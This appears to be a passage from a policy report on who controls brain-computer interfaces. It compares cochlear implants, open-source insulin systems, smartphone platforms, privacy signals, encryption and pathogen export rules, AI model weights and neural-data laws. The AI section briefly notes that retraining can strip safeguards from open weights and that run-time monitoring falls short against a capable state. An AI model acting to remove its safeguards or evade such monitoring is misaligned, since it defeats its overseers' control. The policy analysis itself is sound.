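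Four companies have traditionally supplied most of Europe's cochlear implants. The European Commission's *Case M.10966* (2023), a merger decision covering 13 countries, reports that the Australian company Cochlear's share of sales in 2022 ranged from 40–50% in Poland and Lithuania to 90–100% in Denmark and Ireland. Poland was the only country where a rival, Austria's Med-El, was clearly ahead. Even there, the low ends of the published ranges give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of market concentration above 4,000, more than twice the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) accepted an estimate of 70–80% for Cochlear's share in Britain. Cochlear's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) puts its worldwide share of cochlear and other hearing implants above 60%.

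In the year to June 2026, Cochlear sold 56,692 cochlear implants for A$1,435 million, or about A$25,300 each. Its gross margin was 71%, but its underlying profit after research, marketing and tax was 14% of revenue, not far above the 10% device makers typically keep. Replacement processors, accessories and other services brought in another A$635 million. This income grew partly because Cochlear retired an older processor in some markets. More than 53,000 people moved to its latest processors that year. Many of them probably hear better, but they could not have bought a cheaper processor from Med-El instead.

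The largest price cut came from government bulk buying. In December 2024, China completed a purchase of about 11,000 cochlear implants, according to its State Council. Officials expected the average price, including a processor, to fall from over 200,000 yuan (about $27,800) to about 50,000 yuan. *Cochlear Implant Prices Drop 75% in China's Fifth Round* (Guo, 2024) lists the winning bidders as Cochlear, Med-El, Advanced Bionics and two Chinese makers, Lishengte and Nurotron. The saving came from having a buyer large enough to turn suppliers away, and no one had to publish a design. Cochlear reports that its Chinese sales rose in volume but fell in revenue, and that lower Chinese prices also reduced its services revenue in emerging markets. Bulk buying may therefore help people who already have implants as well as new patients.

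Entry has been very difficult. Oticon Medical, then owned by the Danish company Demant, tried to compete on price, but the CMA found that clinics cared more about reliability and functions. The merging companies told the CMA that a newcomer could wait 10 to 15 years for a return on its investment. One competitor told the European Commission that Oticon's European share had never exceeded 5.5%. Oticon's sales were already falling when it recalled about 4,000 implants in October 2021, and six months later Demant announced it was leaving the business. Larger makers have survived similar faults. *Implantation and reimplantation* (Ketterer, Shiraliyev and colleagues, 2024) mentions recalls by Cochlear in 2011 and by Advanced Bionics in 2004 and 2010.

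Oticon's users did better than those of the failed neural-implant makers, because Cochlear agreed to take over the business and said it would try to develop products compatible with their implants. The CMA approved this sale in May 2024, after blocking Cochlear from also buying Demant's bone-conduction implants. The companies first told the CMA that Oticon's patients would get no repairs, upgrades or aftercare without the deal, but later said that Demant would have continued some support. Patients still had a manufacturer after the sale, but the market went from four suppliers to three, and Cochlear, the dominant company, gained these patients' future business.

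#### What changing implants involves

A cochlear implant user who wants to switch to another maker's processor also needs that maker's implant. The surgeon removes the old device from under the skin and its electrode from the cochlea, then inserts the new implant. Bone and scar tissue make this harder. *Causes and Challenges Regarding Explantation and Reimplantation in Pediatric Cochlear Implant Surgery*, which reviews one surgeon's 440 implantations, reports that bone had grown around the device in every patient who had a replacement. The surgeon removed only two devices in one piece. Alsughayer, Hamed and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of cochlear implant failure and multiple reimplantation*, explain that scarring can force a surgeon to use a shorter, stiffer electrode, and that the new electrode may not go in as far as the old one.

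Even so, the operation usually works. Alsughayer and colleagues found 91 failures among 3,777 implantations at a hospital in Riyadh. Surgeons replaced 80 of the devices, and on average the patients heard as well as before. Eight patients later needed a second replacement, and two needed a third. At a hospital in Freiburg, Ketterer and colleagues counted 214 reimplantations and 4,036 first implantations, and estimated that 95.2% of devices survived ten years.

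New technology didn't improve speech understanding on average. Among 42 Freiburg patients with comparable tests after a device failure, about 60% did better with the new implant, but 11 did worse. Someone whose implant works has little reason to risk understanding speech less well just to use a rival company's processor.

Surgeons in Freiburg replaced 81 hearing implants that had failed. The patients could choose any maker, and all but two stayed with the one they had, although switching would never be easier because they needed surgery anyway. Some may have been satisfied with their maker, while others may have had an implant from the same maker in the other ear or wanted a familiar sound. A common processor standard might therefore lead fewer people to switch than its supporters expect, although the option to switch could still restrain prices.

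#### How close the likeness is

Cochlear implants resemble BCIs most in that a computer outside the body does much of the processing, so better software can help the user without surgery. But a cochlear implant goes in much the same place in everyone, which is one reason so many clinics can look after it, whereas BCI makers put very different electrodes in different parts of the brain. Brain tissue may also tolerate a replacement implant less well than the cochlea does, so the good results from Riyadh and Freiburg may not apply to BCIs.

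A cochlear implant also mainly delivers signals, so its maker learns less about the user than a BCI company could. Cochlear's newest implant, Nexa, reduces this difference a little, because the company plans to use its measurements of the auditory nerve to guide treatment. Cochlear also calls Nexa, which came with an average price increase of 3%, the first cochlear implant with upgradeable firmware. Its users may get improvements that once needed an operation, but they now rely on one company for the software inside the implant as well as the processor outside.

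### Open-source insulin dosing

People with type 1 diabetes automated their insulin dosing without waiting for manufacturers to open their devices. Automated dosing needs a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a controller that calculates how much insulin to give. In 2015 Dana Lewis, Scott Leibrand and other volunteers published OpenAPS, a design for a controller that people could build themselves. Braune, Hussain and Lal (2023), in the *Journal of Diabetes Science and Technology*, describe Loop as the second open-source system of this kind. Nate Racklyeft and Pete Schwamb first developed Loop, which runs on an iPhone.

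Early builders of the open controllers relied on old, closed Medtronic pumps that accepted radio commands from other devices. In 2019 Medtronic recalled those models because a nearby attacker could also send commands and change someone's dose. The FDA knew of no confirmed case of harm, but users were looking for second-hand pumps that the manufacturer wanted to replace. They could use their own controllers only because of a security flaw, which is a poor foundation for software that controls a drug.

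#### Did it work, and did it hurt anyone?

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022). It assigned 97 people, about half of them children, either to a version of the OpenAPS algorithm or to a pump and sensor without automated dosing. Over 24 weeks, the open-source group's time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's fell from 58% to 55%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Nobody in either group had severely low blood sugar or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

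This shows that an open controller can be safe and effective, but not that it works better than a closed one, because the comparison group had no automation. Lewis, a founder of OpenAPS, also had a stake in the result.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop Open Source Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed a larger group, 558 people who had chosen to use Loop. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months, and reported severe lows fell from 181 to 19 per 100 person-years. That drop probably overstates Loop's effect, because the study had no control group and the earlier figure relied on participants' memories. People willing to assemble their own medical device may also be unusually careful.

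Unauthorised systems have caused at least one serious injury. In May 2019 the FDA warned against them after a person needed medical treatment for an insulin overdose. The person had combined an unauthorised program for reading a glucose sensor with an unauthorised dosing system, which gave too much insulin in response to repeated false high readings. Makers of complete systems warn about this danger of mixing parts.

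#### From a hobby to a cleared product

The FDA also gave open software a legal route to market. According to Tidepool, a diabetes nonprofit, the agency created separate classes for pumps that accept outside controllers, the controllers, and sensors accurate enough to guide dosing. A company can therefore get one part cleared without owning the other two.

Tidepool adopted the Loop code in 2018. Its leader, Howard Look, told T1D Exchange that the team brought the code into its existing quality system for regulated products. The FDA received the application at the end of 2020 and cleared Tidepool Loop in January 2023. According to ACP's *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023), the clearance requires a prescription, a user aged six or older, and compatible devices. In HCPLive's *Tidepool Loop Mobile App Receives FDA Marketing Clearance*, Tidepool suggests that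 later applicants can use its clearance as a precedent.

The app still needed a compatible pump. According to DiabetesWise, Medtronic and Tidepool gave up on developing one in 2023, and Insulet put all its resources into its own automated system, Omnipod 5. The FDA could clear a compatible pump but couldn't require a company to build one. A newcomer, Sequel Med Tech, eventually launched one, the twiist, with Tidepool's technology in 2025. Open software helped a competitor enter the market, but about seven years after Tidepool took up the project.

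Openness probably did less to lower prices, because most of the expense is in the sensors, pump and insulin, which users still have to buy. How much freedom users gained depended on the version. Someone who builds Loop at home can change how it doses and accepts the risk, while a Tidepool Loop user gets a cleared product that they can't modify.

People with diabetes also have protections that many BCI users lack. They can check a reading with a finger-prick test, disconnect the pump and inject insulin by hand, and they replace the sensor every week or two. If a speech BCI produces the wrong sentence, a paralysed user may have no other quick way to correct it. The closest BCI parallel to what these volunteers did is an open decoder on an external computer, which a user could stop using without surgery. Rewriting the firmware of a brain stimulator would be far riskier than anything the volunteers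 did.

### Android and iOS

Google publishes Android's core code, and phone makers can use it for free. But most of them also want Google's app store, because few customers will buy a phone without it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), manufacturers had to install Google's search app and its Chrome browser to get the store. They also had to promise not to sell devices running versions of Android that Google hadn't approved. A company could legally change the code for one phone, but it might lose the app store on all its others.

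The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for this in 2018. A lower court struck out the part of the decision on sharing advertising revenue and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's appeal. It upheld the findings that people tend to keep the apps that come with a phone and that Google hadn't shown that quality or user preference alone explained this. It also let stand the rejection of Google's reasons for banning unapproved versions of Android. Batchelor, Terra and Leshev (2026), in *Google Android, the Final Chapter*, expect the judgment to make abuse easier to prove in later cases.

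Google changed its European licences soon after the 2018 decision, so manufacturers didn't have to wait for the final judgment. Still, the legal dispute lasted eight years, more than half the 12 to 15 years an implant may have to work.

Apple never opened iOS in the same way, and for years it allowed apps only through its own store. American courts have nevertheless treated Apple more leniently than Google. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued both in 2020. A judge rejected most of its claims against Apple in 2021 and accepted security as a legitimate reason for having a single store. In 2023 a jury found that Google had illegally monopolised the distribution of Android apps, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2025. One reason is that Google had made restrictive deals with independent phone makers, while Apple makes its own phones. A BCI company might conclude that staying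 fully closed is legally safer in the United States than opening its code with conditions attached.

The American judge did order Apple to let developers link to other ways of paying, and in April 2025 held it in contempt for evading that order. The same month, the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping developers from steering customers to cheaper offers. In March 2025, the Commission had also ordered Apple to give other companies' watches and headphones better access to iPhone features. An implant maker that depends on Apple's interface for BCIs would have good reason to want similar protection.

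Android's open code helped hundreds of manufacturers enter the market and made cheap smartphones possible. It helped rival app stores much less, and developers on both Android and iOS have faced commissions of up to 30%. Apple's control has made iPhones safer, especially because Apple can send a security fix to most of them at once, while many Android users have had to wait for their phone's maker to release one. A company that can update every implant quickly would have the same safety advantage, but like Apple, it could also impose changes that users dislike.

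A dissatisfied phone owner can switch brands within a few years, losing only some apps and a weekend of setup, but someone with a brain implant can't simply switch at the next purchase. Competition law is also usually enforced after a company has become dominant. No BCI maker is dominant yet, and by the time one is, thousands of people may already have its implants.

### Do Not Track, consent requests and wearable data

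Do Not Track was a short message that browsers sent with each page request, and hardly any website obeyed it. LWN reports that Internet Explorer and Safari added it in early 2011 and Chrome in November 2012. Sending the message was easy, and by 2018 all the major browsers could do it, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018).

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many web standards, tried to get browser makers, advertisers and privacy groups to agree on how sites should respond to Do Not Track, a browser message asking them not to track the user. Consumer Watchdog's *Web Standards Group Plans To Continue Do-Not-Track Effort* describes how the Digital Advertising Alliance, the main American trade body in the talks, left them. Advertisers had also objected when Microsoft turned the message on by default, because it then no longer showed that the user had chosen to send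 it. In January 2019 the W3C closed the group, citing too little adoption.

The University of Oxford (2020) is fairer to the sites than their critics usually are. Many publishers, including news outlets, depended on advertising, and a complete ban on tracking would have devastated their businesses. It also explains how the standard could harm its users. The setting could help distinguish one browser from others, so a site could use it to help identify someone who had asked for privacy. Apple removed it from Safari the month after the group closed.

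W3C had hoped that the same mechanism could express consent under European privacy law. People could then have set a preference in the browser and recorded any exceptions there. Baycloud's *The IABEU's Consent & Transparency Framework fails to meet increasing demand*, a blog post from a company that works on consent tools, blames browser makers for barely trying to build the necessary interface and advertisers for refusing to respect the signal. Each site continued to ask for consent separately. Reading 20 new requests a day at three minutes each would take an hour, so it is not surprising that people click without reading.

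This could be worse for someone who uses a BCI to click. If "accept" takes one click and "refuse" takes five, a person who needs several seconds of concentration for each click has to work much harder to protect their privacy. A single setting that every app had to obey would suit BCI users better, as long as the law enforced it. California offers some encouragement because it requires many businesses to respect a newer browser signal, Global Privacy Control. In 2022, the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case partly about ignoring that signal.

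#### When the data can't move

Speakers at the July 2026 summit also warned BCI makers against copying the closed formats of wearables. A typical wristband shines light into the skin, estimates the pulse from the reflection and computes a score for sleep or stress. The owner may be able to download the scores, but another company's score of 80 can mean something different. Without the original signal, nobody can recalculate years of results by a new method, so an owner can switch wristbands cheaply but loses the history.

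In its recommendations for BCIs, the Open Knowledge Foundation argues that companies are already copying the lock-in of cloud and mobile services. It wants people to have the right to transfer their trained neural profile to new hardware. This is more realistic for headsets than for implants, because headsets can place electrodes at standard positions on the scalp. A speech decoder trained on one implant learns the signals of the neurons near that implant's electrodes, and a new implant will pick up different neurons.

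For implants, the original recordings would therefore be more useful than the trained decoder, if they came with labels showing what the user was trying to do. A right to download only the finished text would be as limited as a right to download a sleep score. The new maker could use the labeled recordings to train a general model and then adjust it to the new signals. The shared decoder for T12 and T15 suggests that recordings from different electrodes can help a little.

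### What depends on cheap replacement

In each of these fields, opening one part moved the contest over control to another. Diabetes volunteers with the software still needed a pump, and phone makers with Android's code still needed an app store. Browser makers could send a privacy signal but needed websites to obey it. China obtained cheaper cochlear implants, but patients still need processors from the implant's maker. BCI reformers should therefore identify the part users can't do without before deciding what to open.

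Voluntary cooperation was also unreliable in all four cases. Insulet had its own system to sell, advertisers had revenue to protect, and Google used its licences to protect its search business. Cochlear may well support Oticon's implants for decades, but it has more reason to do so while regulators and hospitals are watching. Contracts or laws can make this support more dependable.

Other lessons depend on users being able to replace the product easily. Phone buyers can leave a bad app store when they next buy a phone, and a diabetic volunteer can quit an experiment the same day. A failed privacy standard doesn't leave anything inside anyone's body. Headsets, and decoders that run on ordinary computers, are similar enough to these products that open experiments and later corrections make sense. With implanted electrodes, a correction that takes eight years may come too late for the people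 who already have them.

For implants, China's bulk purchase is probably the most useful precedent. A public insurer could refuse to cover a BCI unless its maker published the specifications for the link between the implant and the outside computer, and promised to support it for a fixed number of years. The insurer would have to pay enough to keep makers in the market, since a 75% price cut could drive away companies that have barely begun to sell. It would have the most bargaining power now, while makers still need coverage and few patients would lose anything if a maker withdrew.

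## Precedents from dual-use technologies

Disputes over hearing implants, insulin pumps and phones were mostly about price, safety and lock-in. In those over encryption, pathogen research and AI models, people worried more about what criminals or hostile states would do with the technology once it was public. Governments call such technologies dual-use because they have civilian uses but can also serve military or harmful ones. BCIs fit that description, and the US Commerce Department has been considering since 2018 whether to restrict their export.

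### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US law classified strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. In practice, they could sell software abroad only if its keys were short, usually no more than 40 bits. Intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the police feared that wiretaps would become useless.

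The export version of Netscape's web browser used 40-bit keys, which gave little protection, while Netscape's American customers could use 128-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days, using a little over a hundred computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computers about 65,000 times as long, or more than 1,400 years.

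The rules also failed to keep strong encryption in the United States. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Supporters printed the source code of a later version as books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a textbook on encryption but needed a licence for a disk containing the same code.

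Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the export licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, but it withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government let companies export most consumer encryption after a single review and let anyone publish source code after notifying the authorities. Another appeals court held that year that the US constitution's free-speech clause protects source code. Neither case settled how dangerous code must be before the government may stop its publication, so someone who wanted to publish a BCI decoder against the government's wishes couldn't be sure of winning in court.

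After the restriction ended, many websites kept supporting the deliberately weakened methods so that old software would still work. In 2015, 15 years after the rules were lifted, researchers described two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, that could trick modern browsers and servers into using those methods. An implant may have to last about that long, so if a government required weak security in implants today, some patients might still have it in 2041.

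The harms that officials feared did follow to some extent, though they were small at first. The US courts' wiretap report for 2013 lists 3,576 authorised wiretaps. Police encountered encryption in 41 of the state wiretaps and could not get past it in nine. The problem grew when phones and messaging apps began to encrypt data by default, and ransomware gangs now use encryption to lock hospitals out of their own files. But the export rules could hardly have prevented this, since criminals could already get PGP. Banks, shops and hospitals also needed the same methods to protect everyone else's data.

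### Pathogen research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. The NIH helped fund both teams.

That December, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work. Officials hoped to give the full papers to vetted scientists, but nobody had a working system for choosing those scientists or stopping them from passing the papers on. Flu researchers paused such experiments in January 2012, and a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reconsidered both papers in revised form and voted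 to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both came out in full by the end of June, after the Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence for his manuscript.

Governments then shifted their attention from publications to funding and materials. The United States stopped funding some experiments on influenza and related threats in 2014, replaced the pause with a review process in 2017, and ordered a new halt and stricter rules in May 2025. Since 2010, US guidance has also encouraged companies that make DNA to order to check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A 2024 framework told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen orders, though the May 2025 order called for its revision. Unlike censorship, screening can still be useful years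 after a paper has come out, because a supplier can refuse an order, but it works badly if the buyer can find another supplier that doesn't check.

Scientists have used the findings of the two papers to judge which wild viruses deserve most attention. Nobody has publicly linked an outbreak or an attack to the papers, but that is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe. Even if publication had created a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of 14 years without one would still be about 87%.

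### AI models

When a company releases an AI model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it privately and change it. Outside researchers can examine it, small companies can build on it, and no supplier can raise the price or cut off access. But the company can't withdraw the weights if someone finds a dangerous use for them, and further training can remove the model's safeguards.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they run. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use commercially, but none of the 20 was adequate against a capable state running a model itself. Many depend on a cloud provider, so they don't apply to someone who runs open weights on their own hardware.

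The US government has had more success restricting AI chips than model weights. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added export controls on the weights of some closed models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The same document tightened controls on advanced chips and on overseas data centres that rent out computing power.

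In late 2026, the best open-weight AI models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months. A company that holds back a closed model can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but probably not for years.

Anthropic tried to use such a delay with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced the model and, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. This is staged access, in which vetted users get something first and wider release depends on safeguards. Anthropic called the model "a leap" in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found an improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks.

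Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, separates finding software flaws from exploiting them. It combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which test how well models exploit flaws, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. A start-up reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

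The restriction therefore made the most sense for exploiting flaws, where the model was clearly ahead. The first stage lasted about two months, until June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

Two months may be enough for a company that can update its software overnight, but implant makers need longer. If open models match a restricted model after nine months, a browser maker that fixes its flaws in one month has eight months to spare. The St. Jude pacemaker repair, however, took about a year from the public announcement to the approved firmware. On that schedule, patients would spend at least three months with a flaw that anyone could use an open model to exploit. Staged access can also favour large companies. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limited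 to a few major technology companies, and a start-up with 20 implant patients would be unlikely to get such access.

### Military money and export rules for BCIs

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for much of the early work on BCIs. *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* (Platt, 2026) reports that, starting in 2016, one programme gave $65 million to six university and company teams to develop a two-way neural interface. Private investors have since taken over much of the funding.

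NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from a US national commission on biotechnology, suggests that soldiers could use BCIs to control drone swarms. A consultation notice from BIS (2021) also mentioned shared decision-making and help with operating vehicles and aircraft. These uses are still mostly hopes. The same notice estimated that 15–30% of people can't produce brain signals strong enough to operate a BCI, which would be a serious drawback in standard military equipment. Military funding doesn't always have a military purpose. For example, the Defense Department gave a grant for helping people with spinal injuries to walk.

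BIS had first asked about BCIs in 2018, as part of a long list of emerging technologies, and received about 13 comments on BCIs. Several commenters preferred controls agreed with allies. One warned that strict US controls would push research to other countries, and pointed to the harm tighter rules had done to American commercial satellite makers. The 2021 consultation dealt with BCIs alone. Among other things, BIS asked whether controls on software would affect American leadership differently from controls on hardware, and whether someone could tamper with a BCI's data to influence its user.

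The law requires the government to consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect American research, and whether controls would limit the technology's spread abroad. Controls would probably do little to limit the spread of BCIs, because laboratories in many countries already make them. BIS's *Brain Computer Interface (BCI) Two-Day Hybrid Conference at the Department of Commerce* (2023) records that BIS received 18 comments, most of which opposed controls because BCIs help paralysed patients. BIS held the conference in February 2023 to learn more. Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Officials, Advocates Warn BIS Against BCI Tech Export Controls* (2023) reported that BIS officials still thought BCIs might eventually give foreign governments a military advantage.

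According to Platt, BIS had still not finalised a rule as of August 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) reports that a broader rule on emerging technologies went to the White House for review in June, but it is unclear whether that rule covers BCIs.

#### Restricting a buyer

BIS did act against particular buyers. In December 2021, BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* named China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, partly over "purported brain-control weaponry". The notice gave no details of any such weapon. Since then, anyone sending the academy goods covered by US export rules has needed a licence, which BIS will normally refuse.

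Plexon, a small neuroscience company in Dallas, broke this rule. MLex's *US BIS announces enforcement settlement with Plexon Inc* (2026) reports that eight of Plexon's neural recording systems went to a listed buyer between February 2022 and August 2023. Export Law Blog's *Company Fined $1.7M for Export of Animal Mind-Reading Machine* identifies the buyer as the academy, which ordered through Plexon's Asian distributor. It adds that Plexon may not have known where the systems were going. Plexon agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, which BIS suspended on condition that the company audits its exports and commits no further violations for five years.

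The blog argues that the equipment isn't a BCI because it only records from animals' brains. That definition seems too narrow, since many medical BCIs only record, but the blog is right that the violation depended on the buyer. A rule based on the buyer leaves hospitals and other foreign laboratories free to buy the same equipment. But a distributor can get around it by hiding the final customer, and it couldn't have stopped the academy from downloading a published decoder.

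#### Restricting investment

In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed a much broader rule that would bar Americans from most new private investments in Chinese companies that develop or produce BCIs. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) quotes the rule's definition of BCIs, which includes non-invasive systems and associated software. Inside BCI's *US Treasury proposes barring new US private investment in Chinese brain-computer interface* (2026) points out that the rule has no technical threshold and covers BCIs regardless of their purpose, whereas it covers quantum sensors only when they are meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. On its face, the rule would treat a company making EEG headsets for stroke patients like one building equipment for soldiers. The public can comment until 7 December.

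The rule wouldn't cut all ties, because investors could still buy publicly traded shares, and licensing and supply contracts don't count as investments. It might not slow China much either. Platt reports that Chinese BCI companies raised 6.47 billion yuan (about $890 million) in venture funding in the first half of 2026, and most investors from other countries could keep investing. The US Treasury's best reply, in its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), is that American investment often brings intangible benefits that help a company succeed. A well-connected investor can introduce a start-up to engineers and customers, and money from another country may not replace those introductions.

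A month earlier, the commission's staff had recommended faster trials, better coordination between agencies and easier access to neural data held by different institutions, but had not proposed export controls. They also warned about adversaries getting hold of sensitive brain data. Easier access conflicts to some extent with protecting the data, because a collection that makes recordings easier for American researchers to use would also be a better target for foreign spies.

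### Four questions about what to release

Encryption software, pathogen research and AI weights differ in ways that matter for BCIs, and so do the parts of a BCI.

| | Can it do harm without scarce hardware or skill? | Can anyone recall it? | Do defenders gain as much as attackers? | Can one state's restriction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | Yes, by hiding crimes | No | Yes, probably more | No |
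| H5N1 research | No | No | Unclear | Partly, through funding and suppliers |
| Open AI weights | Increasingly | No | If they can fix flaws quickly | Probably only for months |
| BCI decoders | Mostly no | No | Usually | No |
| BCI firmware | Some skill, little hardware | No, but makers can fix flaws | Only with review and fast updates | Not reliably |
| Stimulation methods | No | No | Yes, for treatment | Partly, through devices |
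| Neural datasets | Yes | No | Depends on the data | Yes, before release |

A decoder does nothing until someone connects it to a brain, and the most accurate ones require surgery. Restricting decoders would resemble the encryption rules, and most of the burden would fall on patients and small laboratories. Researchers in several countries already share the code, and US export rules generally don't apply to published software. Unless the government changed that, a control on decoders would bind a company that sold a closed one but not a laboratory that posted a similar one on GitHub. A decoder designed to detect political attitudes, or whether someone recognizes something, with a cheap headset is an exception. Police can buy the headsets and force people to wear them, so publishing a reliable decoder of this kind would remove the main obstacle to its use. A researcher who built one would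 have good reason to withhold it, even if someone else would probably build another within a few years.

Firmware is harder to judge, because an attacker may need only a radio, some skill and a position near the patient. Keeping the code secret might slow an attacker down, but secrecy is losing some of its value. In one of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, AI models break into some of the test systems without the source code or a description of the flaw. A maker that relies on hidden code may therefore be protected for less time than it expects. Staged access, with review and repairs before publication, suits firmware well. If the maker can't update implants quickly, it should delay publication and probably surgery too.

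Methods of stimulation are more like pathogen research, because a written description is useless without specialised equipment and trained people. They are less dangerous than pathogens, since a harmful setting can't spread between people. Hiding settings from doctors would put patients at risk, so it makes more sense to control the equipment, as DNA companies do when they screen orders. Few companies make implantable stimulators, and they could refuse a buyer who had no hospital or ethics approval. This wouldn't stop a state that made its own. For the rare result that seems too dangerous to print in full, such as a tested way to make people passive, journals would need to have a system for vetting readers ready before the paper arrived, unlike in 2012, when nobody had one.

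Someone needs only an ordinary computer to misuse a dataset of brain recordings, and the person recorded can't change their brain signals after a leak as they would a password. Restriction works best for datasets, though, because a rival can write another decoder but can't recreate T15's home recordings without T15. His team's decision to withhold them therefore protects him whatever other laboratories do. The benefits of sharing are real but limited, since combining two people's recordings cut speech errors by about an eighth. Researchers could get some of that benefit by running their models on a secure computer that holds the recordings and taking away only the results, after someone has checked that they don't reveal too much about the people recorded.

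## Laws, standards and proposals that assign control

Lawmakers have mostly started with the recordings too, and the newest laws set conditions for collecting and selling neural data. Few rules cover who may update an implant, who must support it after the maker closes, or whether a rival's decoder may connect to it, so in most places the maker still decides.

### International recommendations

The two broadest texts are not legally binding. In November 2025 the 194 member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted one of them, the Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which UN News (2025) describes as non-binding guidance for national policies. According to a summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions, it covers neural data, and signals such as eye movements and heart rate if someone could use them to infer a mental state. Under the Recommendation,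 governments should keep neurotechnology at work strictly voluntary, give workers a joint say before an employer introduces it, and require simple opt-outs in products such as earbuds with neural sensors.

Workers would gain real power if a government turned UNESCO's Recommendation on neurotechnology ethics into law. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that the Recommendation also addresses companies, but they can ignore it without penalty. The summary mentions no duty to publish a design or keep supporting an implant.

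The *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* (2019) from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, comes closer to supporting openness. It encourages technical standards, joint research before companies begin to compete, and shared infrastructure for pooling and auditing data. It also calls for giving people options to access, correct and delete their own data. However, it calls for open science only "as appropriate", so a company can decide that sharing isn't appropriate.

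In October 2026 the OECD published another paper on neurodata, which included a study of 16 companies in six countries. According to LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation noticed that the companies reported dealing with medical-device regulators but hardly ever with data-protection authorities. The sample is small, but this is a poor sign for principles that depend on goodwill.

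### Chile's constitution

In October 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then tested it in court. He had bought an Emotiv headset and used it with the free licence. Emotiv stored his brain recordings on its servers, and he couldn't export them without a paid licence.

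In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine its headset. This is the clearest case of a court using a neural right against a company, but its reach is modest because a Chilean judgment binds only the parties to the case. Deletion protects privacy, but it doesn't help users who want to move their recordings to another company.

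### American states and the MIND Act

Six US states have passed laws on neural data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026) lists five passed by the summer: Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont. Delaware's governor signed the sixth in September. The first four listed are in force, Delaware's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Vermont's takes effect a year later.

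The states define and protect neural data differently. Colorado protects it only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. California excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, and it lets people limit some uses of their data rather than requiring companies to get consent first. The law firm Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) explains that Vermont and Connecticut cover only data from the central nervous system. A wristband that reads muscle signals would therefore probably fall outside both definitions.

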